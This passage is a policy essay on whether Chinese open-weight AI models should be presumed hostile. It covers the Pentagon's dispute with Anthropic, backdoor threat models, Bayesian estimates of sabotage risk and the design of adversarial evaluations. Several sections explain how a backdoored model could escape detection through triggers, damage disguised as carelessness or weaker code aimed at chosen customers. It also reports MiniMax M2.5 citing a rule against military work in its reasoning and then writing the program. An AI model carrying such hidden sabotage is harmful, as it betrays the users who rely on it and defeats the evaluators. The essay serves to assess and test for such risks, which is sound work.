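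Europeans also worry about losing access to American services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after President Trump sanctioned the prosecutor. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, which later decided to replace the company's office software. A European customer could similarly lose access to an AI model hosted by an American company, but not to weights it had downloaded, whether from Meta or Alibaba.

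In January 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that would let the EU designate countries of cyber security concern and keep high-risk suppliers from those countries out of critical systems. The proposal does not name any countries. It would move Europe closer to the American approach, in which a supplier can be judged a risk because of its home country even if no one has found a fault in its product.

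In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools on office computers and devices, giving ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. It cited the confidentiality of government documents. An official who sends a draft budget to a foreign server loses control of it whichever country the server is in, although what happens to it afterwards may depend a great deal on the country.

### When the supplier was American

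In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk in a dispute over a contract. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions.

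A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. The Pentagon went further by using two laws meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. They define the danger differently:

- Section 3252 of Title 10, a law on defence procurement, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. It does not define "adversary".
- Section 4713 of Title 41, which came with FASCSA, uses the broader phrase "any person".

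Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases without going through the council. In the text published by govinfo, the agency's chief acquisition and information officers must first jointly find a significant supply-chain risk, and the supplier normally gets 30 days to reply. Challenges under this section go to the D.C. Circuit, as do challenges to a FASCSA order. Anthropic challenged the other designation in a federal trial court in California, so two courts considered much the same dispute.

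The courts reached different results. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that in August the California court found the designation before it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech in publicly defending limits on the use of its product. The ruling depended on the government's motive, so finding a real technical risk would not have excused the retaliation.

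On 25 September the appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company believed the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic said in court that it could not switch off or alter a model already running on the Pentagon's classified systems. That is a strong answer about an operation in progress but a weaker one over several years, because outdated models need replacing and the developer decides how to train the next version.

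The military could have the same worry about any company that trains a model it relies on, even one with no foreign owner, no foreign servers and no obligations under foreign law. The DeepSeek order also uses the label "supply-chain risk", but it rests mainly on the fear that a foreign state could read what Americans type. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone what risk the government thinks each company poses.

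A supplier's nationality can be a misleading guide to how much control it keeps after delivery. DeepSeek has no power over an isolated copy of R1, while Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and supplies new versions, so its customers depend on it for much longer. Before release, either developer can train whatever behaviour it likes into its model, so the difference between them is how far a buyer trusts each developer and its government.

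Openly refusing a use is also different from hiding a fault. Anthropic stated its limits during negotiations, which gave the Pentagon the chance to choose another supplier, whereas a developer that plants a backdoor relies on the customer not knowing. The government replies that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's permission, even if the supplier announced its conditions years earlier. This is a good reason to avoid depending on one company's model, but it does not make an open refusal sabotage.

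The dispute was not about how well Claude summarises claims or resists attackers, so the insurer learns nothing new about either from the case. The case does affect companies that sell to the military. Before any formal exclusion order, *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, a law firm's note on JD Supra, advised federal contractors to list every use of Anthropic's technology, identify the contracts involved and plan how to stop using it or isolate it. Contractors need the same kind of list for DeepSeek to comply with the DeepSeek order.

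## The argument for treating foreign models as hostile until tested

DHS excluded DeepSeek without publishing any evidence of sabotage. Booz Allen admitted that it had no proof of deliberate flaws in the code it tested, and still called for a ban. The reasoning behind such positions has five steps:

1. A rival state can force a developer to alter its model.
2. The state has a motive to do so.
3. Ordinary tests could miss the alteration.
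4. The loss could be large.
5. Buyers should therefore presume that the model is hostile, and anyone who wants to use it should have to prove that it isn't.

The first four steps could all be true while sabotage remained very rare, so they do not establish the fifth by themselves.

### Whether Beijing could order sabotage, and would want to

Two American analysts base the first premise largely on China's National Intelligence Law: Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, an article for War on the Rocks, and Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS. However, the law does not mention altering products, and no order to alter a model has become public. Remler argues in effect that the wording hardly matters, because Chinese companies have neither legal grounds nor political freedom to refuse the Communist Party. That is plausible. Anthropic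 openly refused the Pentagon's terms and fought the consequences in court, and it is hard to imagine Alibaba doing the same in Beijing. But for weights that a buyer runs locally, the state would have to give its order before the release.

The motive for sabotage is less certain. An intelligence agency would value a backdoor in a coding model that thousands of American companies use. But the Chinese government also wants foreigners to adopt Chinese models, and one proven backdoor could end that adoption. Remler unintentionally strengthens this objection by arguing that wide adoption gives the party leverage and spreads its ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, the government has less reason to risk those gains by sabotaging the models.

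A government might still take the risk if it expected the secret to last for decades, as the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG did. Remler offers Huawei as a precedent, citing extensive evidence of "technical backdoors" in its products. British inspectors also found defects in them, but Britain attributed these to bad engineering.

### Whether a saboteur could avoid discovery and reach the target

Publishing a model's weights makes sabotage riskier for the saboteur. In July 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it a "misconception" that downloaded models give Beijing a backdoor, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He suggested that openness improves security because outside researchers can inspect the models. The saboteur also cannot destroy the evidence, because copies will survive for years and somebody may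 examine them with much better tools than exist today. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model could use a sabotaged version once and then delete it.

Huang overstated what inspection can currently achieve. Researchers can probe the weights but can't read them like code, and the published scanners work best on small models with simple backdoors. A saboteur could also make the damage look like carelessness. In a webinar on Booz Allen's study, one of the firm's researchers compared the flawed code to a castle wall that has no secret gate but was built with "weaker mortar". Such flaws could be deliberate or the result of incompetence, and another speaker said the cause was still undetermined.

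A released model's weights are also hard to aim at one victim, because everyone downloads the same file, including Chinese companies and suppliers to the Chinese military. The developer does not know who will fine-tune the model or what passwords it will have access to. A hosted service is much better suited to targeting one victim, because its provider can give altered answers to a single account.

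A trigger can partly restrict sabotage to chosen targets. Booz Allen's prompts told the models that the code was for customers such as a US defence contractor, and a European researcher objected that real users do not say this. Booz Allen replied that many do, particularly at start-ups working on government contracts. Neither side gave figures. A secret code like the one in the insurer's example does not depend on what users normally write in their prompts, but the attacker has to get it to the model. Sabotaging released weights is therefore possible but awkward, and a state that wants one company's secrets may find it easier to trick an employee into revealing a password.

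### Domestic models and the burden of proof

The third premise is the strongest. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and the mathematics of sampling supports them. But the same mathematics applies to American models, as does the finding that 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor. Fedasiuk wrote that the difficulty of auditing models is "not about China, but about AI as a technology". He cited the security company Protect AI, which had found about 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Anyone can upload such files, and many may be harmless.

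Only the first two premises are specific to rival states. A Chinese developer acting on orders would control all of the training, whereas an outsider trying to poison an American model would have to get past its developer. This can justify more suspicion of Chinese models, but not the assumption that an American model is clean, since an employee, a hacker or an American agency could also have altered it.

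The burden of proof is another problem. Booz Allen wants to keep models that "cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable" out of government systems and critical infrastructure. If that means proving a model has no backdoor, no developer can do it. Fedasiuk, who also wants stricter rules, accepts that no certificate could guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of backdoors. Claude would fail this test too, so applying it only to Chinese models amounts to banning them.

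Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score in Booz Allen's test, but Booz Allen still concluded that the Chinese models had failed to show trustworthy behaviour and recommended banning them. Kimi's refusals of politically sensitive tasks are a good reason not to use it for those tasks, but they are not evidence that its code is unsafe.

Supporters of a presumption of hostility can reply that the burden of proof need not be impossible to meet. A drug company has to show that its medicine passed agreed trials, not that it will never harm anyone. The same approach works well for agent hijacking, because testers can measure how often attempts succeed and set a limit beforehand, but it works badly for backdoors, because nobody knows what share of a government's backdoors the tests would catch.

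Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the technology industry's letter of 24 July, puts the burden of proof on those who want protections, which it says should be tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, this would mean waiting for the first successful attack, which the victims might never discover if the backdoor was good.

Testing a model as if it were hostile avoids both extremes, because evaluators don't have to assume that its maker is guilty. Anyone who refuses to use the model after it passes needs to estimate how likely it is that the model was sabotaged anyway.

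### How origin and test results combine

Bayes' rule shows how to update such an estimate. Let p be the probability of sabotage before the test, known as the prior. Let s be the share of sabotaged models that the test catches and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged model really is sabotaged is

s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

For a model that passes, replace s with 1 − s and f with 1 − f.

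Suppose 1% of 10,000 models are sabotaged, and a test catches half of the sabotaged models but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. These figures are invented. The test flags 50 of the 100 sabotaged models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so a flagged model has a 50 in 545 chance of being sabotaged, or about 9%. The other 50 sabotaged models pass along with 9,405 clean ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being sabotaged.

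| Prior | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 53% |

A pass roughly halves the probability, whatever the prior. Two officials who agree about the test will therefore disagree about a model that passed it about as much as they did before. Most of the political dispute is about the prior. Someone who thinks Beijing routinely uses companies as instruments might start at 10%, while someone who gives weight to the lack of any confirmed case might start far below 1%. Counting past cases cannot settle this dispute, because the successful ones would still be secret.

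A better test would bring the two officials closer to agreement. To lower a prior of 10% to 0.5% after one pass, the test would have to catch about 96% of sabotaged models with the same rate of false alarms. Five passes on the weaker test would have a similar effect if they were independent, but they probably would not be, since a backdoor that escapes one scanner is likely to escape another that looks for the same signs.

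Other test results change the estimate only if sabotage would make them more likely. DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking barely changes the estimate, because carelessness could explain it as well as sabotage could.

### Why the size of the loss matters

A buyer also has to weigh the risk against the savings. Suppose a Chinese model is $100,000 cheaper than the alternative. Ignoring any risk in the alternative, the buyer comes out ahead on average if the probability of sabotage is below $100,000 divided by the loss it would cause. The losses below are invented too, and the last two columns apply to a model that has passed the test.

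| Use | Loss from sabotage | Break-even probability | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating public web pages | $200,000 | 50% | Use it | Use it |
| Coding agent with company passwords | $5 million | 2% | Use it | Avoid it |
| Software that controls a power grid | $2 billion | 0.005% | Avoid it | Avoid it |

The two officials agree about the translation tool and the power grid, so their different priors matter only for the coding agent. When the stakes are very low or very high, the stakes determine the answer, and much of the argument about how far to trust China is unnecessary.

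An American model with a prior probability of sabotage of only 0.1% would still have about a 0.05% probability after passing, ten times the break-even probability for the grid. The operator has good reason to keep any model away from the controls, or to require a person to approve every action.

Huang answered the fourth premise by saying that companies can run Chinese models in secure "sandboxes" that limit what the models can reach. Sandboxing lowers the loss from a hostile model, and it is often easier than improving the test. It works better for summaries than for code, because code written in a sandbox is usually used outside it. CNAS makes the related point that code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor.

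### Excluding models by origin

Booz Allen recommends that the United States block Chinese and other untrusted models by default from government and critical infrastructure. It bases this recommendation on the untrustworthy behaviour it reported in its tests. It urges quick action because removing Huawei and ZTE equipment has cost billions of dollars, and it expects blocking Chinese models now to be far cheaper than removing them later. It also argues that a ban would be fair because China already keeps American models out of its government.

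The cost argument is reasonable for software that would be slow to replace, but it is stronger for phone masts than for most models. DoorDash expected to switch most of its uses to another model almost immediately. Code that a model has already written would remain, and Booz Allen calls it "untraceable and unmitigable". "Unmitigable" goes too far, because a company can review and repair code without knowing who wrote it. Reciprocity has no bearing on whether Kimi is safe, though it may be a good argument in trade policy.

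Excluding models by origin spares officials the need for a reliable backdoor test. However, they must know where each model came from, and many users do not know this. In the Booz Allen webinar, the company's Brad Medairy recalled a venture capitalist who denied using Chinese models for software development but said "We're using Kimi," which is a Chinese model.

Fedasiuk opposes a general ban because it could not be enforced. People can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites, and the ban would also cover thousands of derivatives whose makers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. This objection is weaker against a rule that covers only government purchases, which the government controls. CNAS adds that banning models without publishing evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies.

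Huang opposes restrictions even more strongly. He told Axios that excellent open models "should be used" and that the government should punish misconduct such as breaking contracts. He warned that relying on a single model would create a single point of failure. That is a good argument for variety, but a market in which everyone builds on Qwen has the same weakness. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang accused some companies of wanting regulations that would benefit them. His own advice deserves the same scrutiny, because Nvidia profits when more people run AI, and he said that free AI should be "great for chips".

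The industry letter makes a similar case without mentioning China. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), including Nvidia, DoorDash and CrowdStrike, whose study of DeepSeek's code is often cited by supporters of restrictions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not sign. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many people can examine and repair open ones. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace.

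By mid-October the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, described procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors.

### One standard for all models

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every capable model, American or Chinese, pass the same safety tests before entering the American market. The article calls it protectionism to reject Chinese open models as too risky while accepting American ones. It also notes that China already requires approval before anyone offers a model to its public. Anthropic also supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but it wants measures against distillation by Chinese companies as well.

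A common standard treats developers fairly, but its value to a buyer depends on what it tests. The proposal in Just Security lists tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. These measure how a model could endanger the public, and would probably not detect one that wrote weaker code for selected customers. The proposal would also let officials withdraw a model after discovering a flaw, but they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

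Fedasiuk's standards are closer to a buyer's needs. He wants American cloud companies to offer only models that meet minimum scores on safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreaking benchmarks, and suggests a certificate like those for electrical goods. Providers would have to disclose where they process users' data. He accepts that sophisticated attackers would get around these rules, and aims to make poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers. He expects the minimum scores to exclude many Chinese models, but a Chinese developer could qualify by improving its model.

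CNAS proposes combining a common standard with restrictions based on origin. CAISI would test Chinese models and publish the results, and NIST would develop standards covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. The Commerce Department could use the results to restrict particular developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or a category of product, as it did with Chinese connected cars in January 2025. The article argues that published evidence would make restrictions more credible to allies and more likely to survive court challenges.

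This order is better than banning first and testing later, but the article prejudges the results by predicting that no Chinese model would come close to passing. GLM-5.2 had already resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. The article also claims that every new Chinese model is more ideologically aligned than the last. Remler cites a rise from 9.3% for DeepSeek's R1 to 25.7% for R1-0528 in Chinese, but the newer V3.1 scored only 12%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next about 14%.

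The standard would not be entirely neutral either, since a model slanted towards Washington's views could pass the ideology test. CNAS also treats the presence of backdoors as measurable, but researchers can measure this only for backdoors they plant themselves, not yet for well-hidden ones.

### Rules that depend on use

Under a third approach, a model's permitted uses depend on how much damage it could cause in each setting. Tech Policy Press reports that the analyst Paul Triolo listed a ban limited to critical infrastructure and high-risk uses among options for an American executive order. The House committees' recommendation on federal work and high-risk infrastructure is similar but applies only to Chinese models.

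Several advocates of other policies also accept different rules for different uses. Fedasiuk would bar federal contractors and organisations that handle sensitive government information from using models whose servers are in, or accessible from, a rival country. Even Booz Allen would let ordinary companies use foreign models for sensitive coding if the models are independently tested, their use is controlled by contract and the company monitors them continuously.

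This approach fits the loss calculation best. It would allow the translation tool without first settling how likely Beijing is to sabotage a model. CNAS objects that the line between critical and ordinary uses is unstable because code moves from one to the other. A rule could partly address this by applying where the code ends up. For example, a grid operator would have to inspect the programs it installs, whichever model or person wrote them. Regulators would still have to sort thousands of uses into categories, and companies would have an incentive to describe theirs as harmless.

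### What an adversarial evaluation would contain

Each of these policies works better with good tests. Booz Allen's study and CAISI's evaluations supply many of the parts, and the experiments with planted backdoors suggest others:

- **The exact product.** Testers record the hashes of the weights, chat template and scripts, then run the version that customers will use on an isolated machine and log every attempt to reach the internet.
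- **Changes of customer.** They give the model identical tasks for different customers, including neutral ones and counterparts from other countries. Whoever grades the code should not know which customer it was for.
- **A search for triggers.** They try dates, names and languages that an attacker might choose, run scanners on the weights and compare them with a clean copy if one exists.
- **Attacks by outsiders.** An automated attacker keeps improving its attempts to hijack or jailbreak the model.
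- **The model's reasoning.** They read the text that the model writes before its answer, where it is available.
- **Known sabotage.** Another team secretly mixes models with planted backdoors and clean ones into the test, so that the examiners' misses and false alarms can be counted.

Booz Allen's reasoning records show why the fifth item is useful. When asked for missile-telemetry software, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning but still wrote the program. Booz Allen reports that the code was worse than usual and tried to load six software packages that did not exist. According to the webinar, when the customer was an American agency, some models produced 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about Chinese policy before an ordinary coding task. This looks more like distraction than sabotage, though a model's written reasoning may omit what caused its answer.

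The last item supplies the figures needed to apply Bayes' rule. Without it, evaluators who get a clean result don't know how often their tests would have detected a backdoor. The measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the other team thought of.

Booz Allen warns that many companies run each test prompt only once before buying a model, although the same model may refuse a request one time and write poor code the next.

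### Who could run it, and what it would cost

CAISI is the natural choice in the United States, since it already has the staff and many of the tests. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering at least hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship. According to CNAS, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Three days is too short for a serious search for backdoors, so the department would have to state in any quick report that this work was unfinished.

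The national laboratories could run classified tests, which Remler recommends for military planning, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Allied institutes could repeat the public tests, which would make the results harder to dismiss as American protectionism. The Atlantic Council also favours shared standards with European and other democratic allies. Just Security mentions a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry body under government supervision, and suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually be best. China might accept such an agency more readily than CAISI, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust it with sensitive methods of attack.

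Cloud companies that sell access to the models could also test them, but few say they do. CNAS found that Microsoft was the only major provider to have publicly claimed to test the Chinese model R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, and it leaves the testing to customers. Customers can hire consultants such as Booz Allen to do it, though a firm that sells tests has a reason to find that more testing is necessary.

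Remler proposed at least $10 million to $20 million a year for CAISI's work on Chinese models. CNAS later estimated that a strong CAISI would cost $60 million a year in total, including regular evaluations of those models. The $60 million is about 1% of the approved claims for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural America.

Most of the money would go to the experts who test the code. Generating 410 programs for each customer description would be enough to detect an effect the size of CrowdStrike's in a single planned comparison. With 27 descriptions, that comes to about 11,000 programs, whereas Booz Allen scored 1,016 across all five of its models. At about 450 lines per program and 12 tokens per line, the code would take 60 million tokens, or roughly $260 at GLM-5.2's list price. Ten times as many tokens for reasoning would add about $2,600. But if an expert earning $100 an hour spent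 half an hour trying to break into each program, the labor would cost more than $550,000 for one model.
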